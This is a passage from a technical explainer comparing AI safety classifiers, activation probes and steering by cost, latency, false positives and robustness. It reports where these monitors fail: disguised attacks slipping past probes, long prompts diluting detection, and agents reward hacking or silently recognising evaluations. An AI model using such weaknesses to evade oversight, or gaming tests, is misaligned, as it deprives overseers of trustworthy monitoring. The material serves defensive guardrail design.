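The credit removes most of the difference. When one of Anthropic's own classifiers declines a request, the refusal normally includes a token that the application can return with its retry within five minutes. Anthropic then bills the retry as though the conversation had been on the second model from the start, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. A company that uses its own trigger to switch models, as the legal assistant would, gets no token and pays the full amount.

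The cost of a prompt change depends on where the new text goes. Inserting it at the start invalidates the cache and costs 50 cents, while appending it at the end adds only the price of 100 new tokens.

The same choice affects delay. For the company's own 8-billion-parameter model, processing 100,000 tokens takes about 4.2 quadrillion operations, including attention. Assuming hardware that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, this delays the first word by about 10 seconds. Appending 100 tokens to a cached conversation takes about 0.02 seconds.

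Until recently, appended text had to go in the user's turn, where a customer could imitate it. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a way to append an instruction that has the same authority as the system prompt. In a beta version, the developer can also limit the instruction to the current turn. Once the customer writes again, the model no longer receives it and the company no longer pays for it.

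Software between the application and the model can undo this saving without anyone noticing. LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, reports that a small compatibility patch moved appended system messages to the top of the prompt. Every request still returned a correct answer. The lost saving showed up only in the count of tokens read from the cache, which LiteLLM's tests and monitoring did not measure.

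These costs matter less for short conversations. Handing 2,000 tokens to Opus 4.8 without the credit costs 1.25 cents, which few companies would notice on an occasional request.

### How long the customer waits

A check can run before the main model starts, alongside it, or after it finishes. The customer may notice a delay before the first word or before the answer is complete, and a design can do well on one and badly on the other.

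A text classifier that runs before the main model adds its full running time to both delays. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard model took 0.067 seconds per example when it classified directly and 0.664 seconds when it first generated arguments for and against. The production system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) has a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls, excluding network time. It meets this target partly because its guard model outputs a single token, "allow" or "block".

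The application can reduce this delay by starting the classifier and the main model together and holding back the answer until the classifier finishes. The extra wait is then the classifier's time minus the main model's time to first token, or zero if the classifier is faster. If the first token takes 0.1 seconds, the direct guard adds no delay and the reasoning guard adds about 0.56 seconds.

This works well for blocking, where the only waste is the main model's unused computation, but less well for a prompt change or a hand-off, where the application has to start again with the new prompt or model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* confirms that when a classifier declines a request before any output, the wait for the first byte includes the time spent on the declined attempt. Steering with a trigger at an early layer avoids the restart, since the software can test the request and add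 the vector in the same prefill pass.

For checks on the answer, *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the trade-off. The paper's average answer has 160 tokens in 16 sentence-sized chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. The table applies the formulas to a model that writes 50 tokens per second, a speed assumed here, and leaves out the prefill pass.

| When the check runs | First words appear | Answer complete |
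|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.02 s | 3.20 s |
| Once, after the whole answer | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| After each chunk, with the model paused | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| On each chunk, while the model writes the next | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

Checking once at the end adds little to the total time, but the customer looks at an empty screen for more than three seconds. Checking while the model keeps writing takes no longer in total and shows the first words after 0.24 seconds, provided the checks run faster than the model writes. Here the checks would fall behind only if the model wrote more than about 280 tokens per second.

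A small classifier can be fast enough to check every token. The 1-billion-parameter guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) takes 3.7 milliseconds per decision, compared with 9.8 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter model it was paired with and 99.2 for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) ran a small classifier once after each answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. Generating the answer took 7 to 9 seconds, and the classifier took about a tenth of a second.

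Combining several classifiers can add more delay. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured the average response time of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary requests. Two classifiers on the input reduced it by 0.02 seconds, perhaps because a blocked request needs no answer. Four classifiers, two on the input and two on the output, added 0.48 seconds. Five classifiers plus a safety reminder in the prompt added 2.16 seconds.

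Measured times for steering mostly agree with the operation counts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an unsteered 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 60.88 milliseconds per token. Three steering methods, two of which test every token against a threshold, took 60.62 to 61.29. These differences are noise, but the test ran one request at a time, not the batches that a busy server processes together. *Dr. No* (2026) uses gated steering to make a model decline questions about images that it can't answer. With steering, the time for ten questions rose from 839 to 847 milliseconds, which is also within the variation between runs.

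But counting operations can badly underestimate delay when the surrounding software is slow. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), steering a robot-control model raised the time per call from 127 to 159 milliseconds, or 25%. Simple and complicated steering methods took almost the same time, because the delay came from the hook, which interrupts the model to run extra code. The hook ran ten times per call and took about 3 milliseconds each time. An interruption of about 3 milliseconds at every token would noticeably slow a language model that takes 10 milliseconds per token.

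More elaborate methods also add noticeable delay. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a small network that computes a new adjustment for each token, and generation takes 1.39 to 1.52 times as long. *ADTGuard* (2026) uses a more complex detector than a linear probe on the model's activations. With a 1,000-token prompt, it delays the first token by 24 milliseconds and each later token by 2.3 milliseconds, so an answer of 1,024 tokens takes about 2.4 seconds, or 12%, longer. Reading activations therefore adds almost no delay when well-written software uses a linear probe, but developers should measure the delay of other methods.

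### How many triggers are false

A trigger that seems accurate can still fire mostly on the wrong requests if the target category is rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 asks for individual legal advice, and that the trigger fires on 95% of those and on 1% of all other requests. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are on target, and the trigger catches 95 of them. It also fires on 999 of the other 99,900, so 999 of its 1,094 firings, or 91%, are false positives.

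In general, with a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the share of triggers that are false is:

(1 − b)·f / ((1 − b)·f + b·d)

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the triggers in this example to be right. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, since even perfect detection leaves 91% of triggers false. The base rate matters as much as the false-positive rate. If the company rents out flats and 1 message in 20 asks for legal advice, only 17% of triggers are false at the same detection and false-positive rates. A developer should estimate the base rate from real traffic before choosing a threshold, because a test set that is half legal questions would not reveal the problem.

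Published false-positive rates vary widely. Luo and Han tested their combinations on 250 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The pair of input classifiers wrongly rejected 1.2% of them, and the larger combinations rejected 7.2% to 8.0%. Ordinary customer messages should cause fewer errors.

A second check removes many of the false positives. If another classifier with the same error rates checks the 1,094 flagged requests, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it clears all but 10 of the 999 false positives and still flags 90 of the 95 true positives. The share of triggers that are false drops from 91% to 10%. Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same messages, so the actual gain would be smaller.

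### What each mistake costs

The 999 false positives do much more damage after some actions than others. In this comparison, a harmless request that gets no useful answer counts as one lost answer. The table's percentages for a prompt change and a hand-off are assumptions, and a developer would have to measure the real rates. The steering figure is the rate at which Hermes refused harmless prompts in Lee and colleagues' main experiment when steering was always on.

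| Action | Share of a useful answer lost per false positive | Lost answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 100% | 999 |
| Steer towards refusal | 92% | about 920 |
| Change the prompt | 10%, if the model wrongly obeys one time in ten | about 100 |
| Hand off | 5%, if the second model is nearly as good | about 50 |

When the trigger fires by mistake, steering towards refusal is almost as bad for the customer as blocking, because it overrides the model's own judgement of whether to answer. Blocking at least shows a message the company has approved, so the customer knows what happened and can rephrase.

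A trigger is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs these losses. If we assume for simplicity that every action works on the 95 legal questions the trigger catches, blocking is worthwhile only if one piece of unwanted legal advice is more than about 10 times as bad as one lost answer (999 / 95). The hand-off is worthwhile if the unwanted advice is only about half as bad as a lost answer. The first ratio is easy to accept for biological weapons, but it may not be for advice about a deposit.

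Steering towards something other than refusal can do less damage, but the damage is harder to see because the customer gets an ordinary-looking answer that is more likely to be wrong. In the experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one method added an honesty vector whenever an activation fell below a threshold. The activations of many neutral tokens also fell below it, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped from 82.2% to 65.8%. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same method lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so a developer can't assume that a threshold which is harmless on one model is harmless on another.

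False positives also cost the company money if it hands flagged requests to another model. When every conversation has 100,000 tokens and the company gets no credit, a trigger that fires on 1.1% of requests adds an average of 0.66 cents to a request that would otherwise cost about 2.6 cents. Nine-tenths of the added cost comes from requests that needed no intervention. With 2,000-token conversations, the same trigger adds only about 2% to the cost.

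Anthropic accounts for false positives in its pricing. When a classifier declines a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic charges for the request only in categories where it has measured few false positives. As of September 2026, these were biology, the development of competing models and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic does not charge for refusals at that stage in cybersecurity, where harmless work triggers the classifier more often.

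At a 1% false-positive rate per message, a customer who sends 20 harmless messages has about an 18% chance of setting off the trigger at least once, if the errors are independent. After a hand-off, Anthropic's service sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals but keeps a wrongly flagged customer on that model. Anthropic describes an answer from the fallback model as a far better experience than an outright refusal. In its own apps, Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try the original model again.

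## Is a trigger that reads activations better than one that reads text?

A trigger that reads activations (a probe) could use less compute than a text classifier, make fewer mistakes, be harder to fool by rewording a request, or detect something the text doesn't show. It can have any of these advantages without the others. There is strong evidence that probes use less compute. The other three advantages depend heavily on how the developer builds the probe and which text classifier it is compared with.

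### Lower cost

By the operation counts above, a probe adds almost nothing to the main model's computation. It is harder to tell how much compute the probe saves in a whole system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's production safeguard uses about 40 times less compute than an earlier design, but several changes contributed to that reduction.

The paper compares four systems for detecting questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest uses one text classifier on the request and another on the answer, so neither scores the two together. Anthropic then tried an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request and uses 50% more compute. The other two are the cascades from the calculation above. The older one screens with a smaller text classifier and the production one with a linear probe.

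| System | Compute (oldest = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses that testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

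The 40-fold reduction is the drop from 150 to 3.5. The drop from 150 to 27.8 came from the cascade, more efficient software and newer classifiers, without using activations. Updating the larger classifier alone accounts for a factor of 3 of that drop. The probe contributes the remaining factor of 8. A company that uses only text classifiers could therefore get a good part of the reduction.

Anthropic's first published version of these classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the oldest system in the table adds about as much, the production system adds about 0.8%.

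Only a company that runs its own model can save this much. A company that rents a closed model and runs a small open one just to have activations to probe pays for the open model's forward pass on every request. The probe then costs about as much as a text classifier the size of the open model, or about half as much if it needs only a middle layer and the software stops the forward pass there.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

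At each token, Anthropic's probe joins the activations from every layer into one long list, ψ, and computes a score from it with learned weights W and a constant b:

z = W·ψ + b

A standard function, σ, converts the score into a probability of harm, with a score of 0 becoming 50%.

A probe that can stop an answer midway is hard to train because it has to score the answer after every token, while each training label covers a whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. A probe trained to match the label at every token would learn to score that harmless paragraph at 50%.

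Anthropic's researchers made two changes to the usual training. One is to smooth the scores by averaging each with the 15 before it:

z̄ = (sum of the last 16 scores) / 16

Suppose one stray token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. The average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, so the probe still classifies the text as harmless. Harmful text usually scores high for many tokens in a row. In live use, the system replaces this 16-token window with a moving average that favours recent tokens, because it needs to store only one number between tokens.

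The other change is a weighted loss. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and here it is a weighted average over all the positions in the exchange:

loss = Σ w·error(label, σ(z̄)), with w = exp(z̄/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. For an exchange with smoothed scores of −4, −2 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. If the exchange is harmful, training barely penalises the low scores near the start, so the probe can keep treating a harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, training penalises the mistaken 3 almost in full. This suits a system in which a single confident mistake cuts off a customer's answer.

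The probe let through fewer attacks with either change alone, and the fewest with both. Reading every layer also worked better than reading a few.

The labels came from a text classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, which gave each exchange a probability of harm, so the probe approximates a text classifier using less compute. Simple yes-or-no labels from the process that generated the training conversations worked about as well. A developer therefore doesn't strictly need a large classifier first, but does need many labelled examples, and the probe will learn any mistakes in them.

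### Accuracy against fine-tuned classifiers

Anthropic compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract information about weapons. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

At that setting, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Setting the threshold on general conversations can hide this kind of error, because few of them are about chemistry or biology. Similarly, a trigger in the legal assistant could look accurate on ordinary customer messages but fire whenever somebody asks what a small claims court is.

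Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of text classifiers did. For a company that can afford both, this is the more useful finding. When the researchers ranked the attacks by each detector's score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. The earlier calculation of how many false positives a second check removes assumed that the two checks make independent errors, and a probe and a text classifier come closer to that than two text classifiers do.

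The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the combinations' results. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and Haiku, so the effect is probably small. When the probe also decided which exchanges Haiku would read, the combination stopped more attacks than Haiku alone and used a hundredth as much compute.

After the production system runs the text classifier, it computes a final score as 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, whereas the first published version had refused 0.38%. The improvement can't be credited to the probe, since the cascade of two text classifiers had already reached 0.036%.

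Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found one serious weakness. Anthropic counts an attack as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. No attack succeeded on all eight. The production system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses of the four systems, but the numbers are too small to rank them with confidence. At the rate for the two text classifiers, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about half the time. The systems also protected different Claude models. The results are good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the compute the safeguard needs without weakening it, but not that it made the safeguard stronger.

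### Inputs unlike the training data

Anthropic's comparison used attacks on one subject, and these were of the same general kind as the training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested probes on unfamiliar inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes use activations from one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They classify only the request, not the answer. These requests are hard to identify because a programmer checking code for security holes may ask nearly the same questions as an attacker.

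The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and short conversations, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. It made these long prompts by surrounding a short request with whole collections of code. The simplest linear probe, which averages its scores over every token, missed 99% of the attacks in them. Averaging dilutes the signal from an attack, as it does in CAST, but the effect is larger here because a 500-token attack makes up only 1/1,800 of a 900,000-token prompt.

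Taking the highest point of a moving average reduced the misses to under 2%, but it also caused false alarms, because longer prompts have more chances to produce one stray high score. This probe flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights must add up to 1, so 900,000 irrelevant tokens can still outweigh a short attack. MultiMax, the team's own design, uses several learned scorers, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up the results. The design they chose for further tests computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. It can detect a short attack, but one odd token is less likely to trigger it.

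They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently found solutions similar to MultiMax.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
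| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest 10-token window (the team's choice) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reading the text | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
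| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last column reflects Google's priorities. A false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false positive on a harmless security question. A company with other priorities could rank the detectors differently.

Some text classifiers also fail on long prompts. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three language models, missed more than half of the attacks in them. Training on long prompts solves the problem for the attention probe, but it takes 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, because the activations for a million-token prompt fill a lot of memory. The probe's design also affected the error far more than its random starting point did. The team trained each type of probe 100 times from different starting points, and keeping the best run usually reduced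 the error by less than half a percentage point.

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but their results put Flash and Pro slightly ahead of every probe. The margins of error are wide enough that the best probes can fairly be called about as good as those two models. The probes also had an advantage, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas the language models had only a written instruction and no special training. Anthropic's comparison is fairer in this respect because it used fine-tuned text classifiers.

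As at Anthropic, combining a probe with a language model worked best. The combined system uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the prompts in between to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the chosen probe or Flash alone, and a cascade at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost still did better than Flash. These margins of error overlap too, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes based on this work on Gemini.

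A company can also build a cascade from probes alone. Kramár and colleagues describe a 2025 probe by Oldfield and colleagues that adds more complicated terms at each stage. The first stage is an ordinary linear probe. The next adds products of activations, such as w·x₁·x₂, which lets two signals count for more together than separately. For the legal assistant, one signal might be that the message concerns the law and the other that the customer is describing their own situation. The system computes the extra terms only when the simpler ones give an uncertain result, so easy inputs take less computation.

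### Resistance to rewording

Probes could plausibly resist rewording, because a language model has largely interpreted a sentence by its middle layers, so two phrasings of one request should produce similar activations. But a probe is only trained to separate two sets of examples. If all the harmful examples are blunt commands and all the harmless ones are polite questions, it can separate them by detecting tone.

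Dong and colleagues detected repeatedly rewritten instructions almost perfectly, which supports the optimistic view. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) offers different evidence. Reward hacking means satisfying the test for a task without doing the task, for example by copying the answers. Goodfire's researchers used simple, artificial code examples to find a direction for reward hacking in the activations of open models. They then searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated the direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. It shares almost no wording with the code, so the direction seems to track the idea of gaming a test.

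However, that passage only describes cheating, so firing on it would be an error, just as it would be for a legal trigger to fire on a general question about malpractice. A probe can recognise a subject in any wording and still fail to distinguish discussing something from doing it.

The Gemini experiments compare a probe and a language model on the same attacks. The chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of the attacks in their plain form. When the team applied published jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. When the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new disguise for every attack, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Published jailbreaks often leave conspicuous traces in the text, which might explain why they made the attacks easier for the probe to spot, but the researchers didn't test this.

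A similar probe, which differs only in how it combines token scores, missed 23% of the newly disguised attacks. So resistance to rewording depends on the probe's design and the kind of rewording, not just on reading activations. Kramár and colleagues also state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Probes may have a clearer advantage when the main model can decode something that a smaller text classifier cannot. Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues (2025), who found that probes defend better than language models against requests written in cipher. The main model has to decode such a request to answer it, so the decoded meaning is present in its activations.

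Activations can also be deliberately disguised, so a low score from a probe does not prove that an input is harmless.

The simplest check for dependence on wording is to train a basic word-count classifier on the same examples as the probe. If it does equally well on the test set, the test gives no evidence that the probe has learned anything beyond which words appear. The legal assistant's test set also needs messages whose wording suggests the wrong category. For example, "When can a tenant sue a landlord?" contains the vocabulary of a legal dispute but is a request for general information, while "He still has my deposit. What would you do in my place?" contains no legal terms but is a request for advice on the customer's own case.

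### Asking the main model to judge the conversation

Probes save compute largely by reusing what the main model has already computed, and a text-based check can do the same. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system appends a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and includes a one-sentence reason.

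The conversation is already in the attention cache, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. This adds less than 2% to the computation, according to the Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026). The user doesn't see the assessment, and the system leaves it out of the rest of the conversation.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, not how much harm both missed. The stronger classifier reads its instructions and the conversation from scratch, which takes far more compute.

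The quality of the assessment depends on the size of the model. 凤凰网 describes a test on four sizes, in which the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, again at 1% false positives. Anthropic trained the models to make these assessments with Claude Mythos Preview as the teacher. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the models still caught nearly as many cases in the missing category. A language model can apply its general understanding of what fraud is, which is an important advantage over a simple probe that has only its examples to define the category.

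Self-assessment works poorly for blocking requests as they come in. In one test, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. A blocked attacker learns immediately which message triggered the check and can keep trying variations. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments for later review, which doesn't give the attacker this feedback. Every night, its software groups the flags by organisation and passes accounts with many serious ones to the safety team.

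Grouping flags by account also makes the 1% false-positive rate tolerable. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 93% of individual flags will be false. But a harmless account with 100 conversations in a day will get about one false flag on average, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million if the errors are independent. Often they won't be independent, since a security researcher may ask alarming questions all day, so a person still has to review the flagged accounts. In one case, reviewers traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single business customer, and Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

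For the legal assistant, a check that runs after the answer can't stop the model from telling a customer to sue. But the company can use it to measure how often its faster trigger misses such requests, which it can't learn from the trigger's own records. A company that rents its model could imitate the method by adding a question to the end of each conversation, but this would not save money at the prices above. Opus 5.5 would cost 0.06 cents per conversation (0.04 to read 2,000 cached tokens and 0.02 to write a ten-token verdict), compared with about 0.02 cents for Haiku 5.5 to read the same conversation.

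### What the text doesn't show

A model computes its activations from the text and its own weights, so the activations for a customer's message contain no evidence about the customer that isn't in the message or the earlier conversation. They contain the model's interpretation of that evidence, which a sufficiently capable text classifier could also reach. This limits what a probe can add for the legal assistant, where the trigger only needs to identify what the customer is asking for.

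A trigger that reads activations can have an advantage when the developer wants to know something about the model itself, such as whether it is working towards a goal that it hasn't written down. Someone who has only the text can't reconstruct what the model computed, because that requires the weights.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release using written descriptions of its activations. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that Claude had concluded it was being evaluated, although it never said so in its output. To produce these descriptions, one copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate, so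 the description has to carry real information about the original.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The approach also loses the main advantage of a probe, which is that it needs little compute, because a full-sized language model has to write every description.

Goodfire's reward-hacking probes are much cheaper and detect only one kind of misbehaviour. The company tested three leading open models on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its probes detected cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the finding fits a wider concern about how much written reasoning reveals.

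In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team warns that reading what models write may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team now treats better monitoring of activations as urgent. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

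## Is steering a better action than a prompt, a refusal or another model?

A trigger accurate enough to switch on steering can also switch on something simpler. When the legal assistant's trigger fires on the question about the deposit, the application could return a sentence approved by the company's lawyer, add a written instruction or call another model. To steer, the company has to run its own copy of the model, build a vector and choose its layers and strength, and the steered refusal may still contain a false statement such as "I am not an AI".

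This objection is strongest when the company wants a refusal, because sending a fixed message guarantees one. It is weaker when the company wants an ordinary answer with one change, such as a different tone, which a fixed message can't provide. Supporters of steering have three main replies.

One argument for steering is that it can change an answer by degrees. The developer can raise or lower the strength, and newer methods set it separately for each token. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a story about a monkey that loves them. In one version, the monkey ate cheese, a substitution that blocking can't make. In another, the story drifted into text files and a variable called m. A written instruction to avoid bananas might have worked just as well, but the comparison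 did not include one.

Another argument for steering is that it adds no text, so it takes no space in the attention cache and leaves no instruction for the customer to extract. But by the formulas in *On representation steering*, a 100-token instruction fills only about 2.4% of the cache in a 4,096-token conversation, and less in a longer one. Wu also points out that steering vectors need extra files and integration work.

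The third reply is that steering is harder for users to override than a prompt. Wu's RePS method trains a vector on pairs of answers, one containing a concept and one without it. When used to suppress a concept, the vector resisted jailbreaks that defeated a prompt with the same purpose. This is an advantage over a prompt but not over a fixed refusal, because once the trigger blocks a request, the model writes nothing that a jailbreak could change.

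| Claimed advantage | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Changes an answer by degrees | Tested against always-on steering, but not against a gated instruction |
| Adds no text | Saving calculated, and small |
| Harder to override | Tested against a prompt, but irrelevant to a fixed refusal |

### AxBench and the lead of plain prompting

Until 2025, most papers on steering compared one steering method with another on a few behaviours. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods, including plain prompting and fine-tuning, on 500 concepts, using two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer to an unrelated request.

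A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the request, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a vector that forces the bridge into every sentence but ruins the answer gets 0.

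Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.894. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns one vector for both detecting a concept and steering, averaged 0.543. The difference of averages, the simplest way to compute a steering vector, scored 0.239. The steering methods scored lower despite having more tuning. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five requests and tested the best one on five others, whereas a language model wrote each prompt once.

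AxBench also shows that a direction can detect concepts well but steer poorly. The direction learned by a linear probe was among the best for detecting concepts, with an AUROC of 0.940, but its steering score was 0.098.

Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 grew with model size. At the same layer, ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 on the smaller Gemma and 0.630 on the larger one, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. Larger models follow instructions better, which directly helps prompting.

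The benchmark has limits as evidence about the legal assistant. Its concepts came from a catalogue of internal model features, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge leans towards particular words and misses more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the test requests were chosen at random rather than designed to test each concept. Inserting a subject is also a different task from refusing, and CAST's high refusal rates with steering always on suggest that refusal may be easier to steer.

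### What later steering methods recovered

Later methods closed most of the gap on this benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) collected earlier scores and added its own method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). The table gives scores for concepts from layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
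| ReFT-r1, one layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector at one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer, a second network that designs each intervention | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The prompting score is reliable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reran the test on the larger model with prompts averaging 93 tokens and got 1.079. PSR's lead on that model is therefore real but small, about 4%. The lead is larger on the smaller model, but the steered answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

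PSR works by copying a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte run the same answer through the model twice, with and without a written instruction in front of it, and subtract the activations. The difference shows what the instruction does inside the model at each token. It turns out to be large at some tokens and almost nothing at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. PSR therefore learns a strength for each token from the activation h itself:

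h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are learned numbers. If w·h + b is negative, the strength is zero and the token stays unchanged, so PSR has a small gate at every token. Training adjusts w and b until the steered activations match those the instruction produced.

This success slightly weakens the case for replacing prompts. For the personality-trait tests, PSR was trained only on instructions that already worked on the model, so a developer who can train it that way already has a good prompt. HyperSteer also starts from a written steering instruction. The developer gains a version of the instruction that adds no text to the input and has an adjustable strength.

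The same study tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A language model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned every steering method until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
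| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The steering method matters far more than the choice between steering and prompting. PSR at every layer roughly equals a prompt on two models and beats it on the third, while the plain vector performs far worse on all three. Most of the gated systems discussed below use similarly simple vectors, so better vectors might improve them as much as better gates would.

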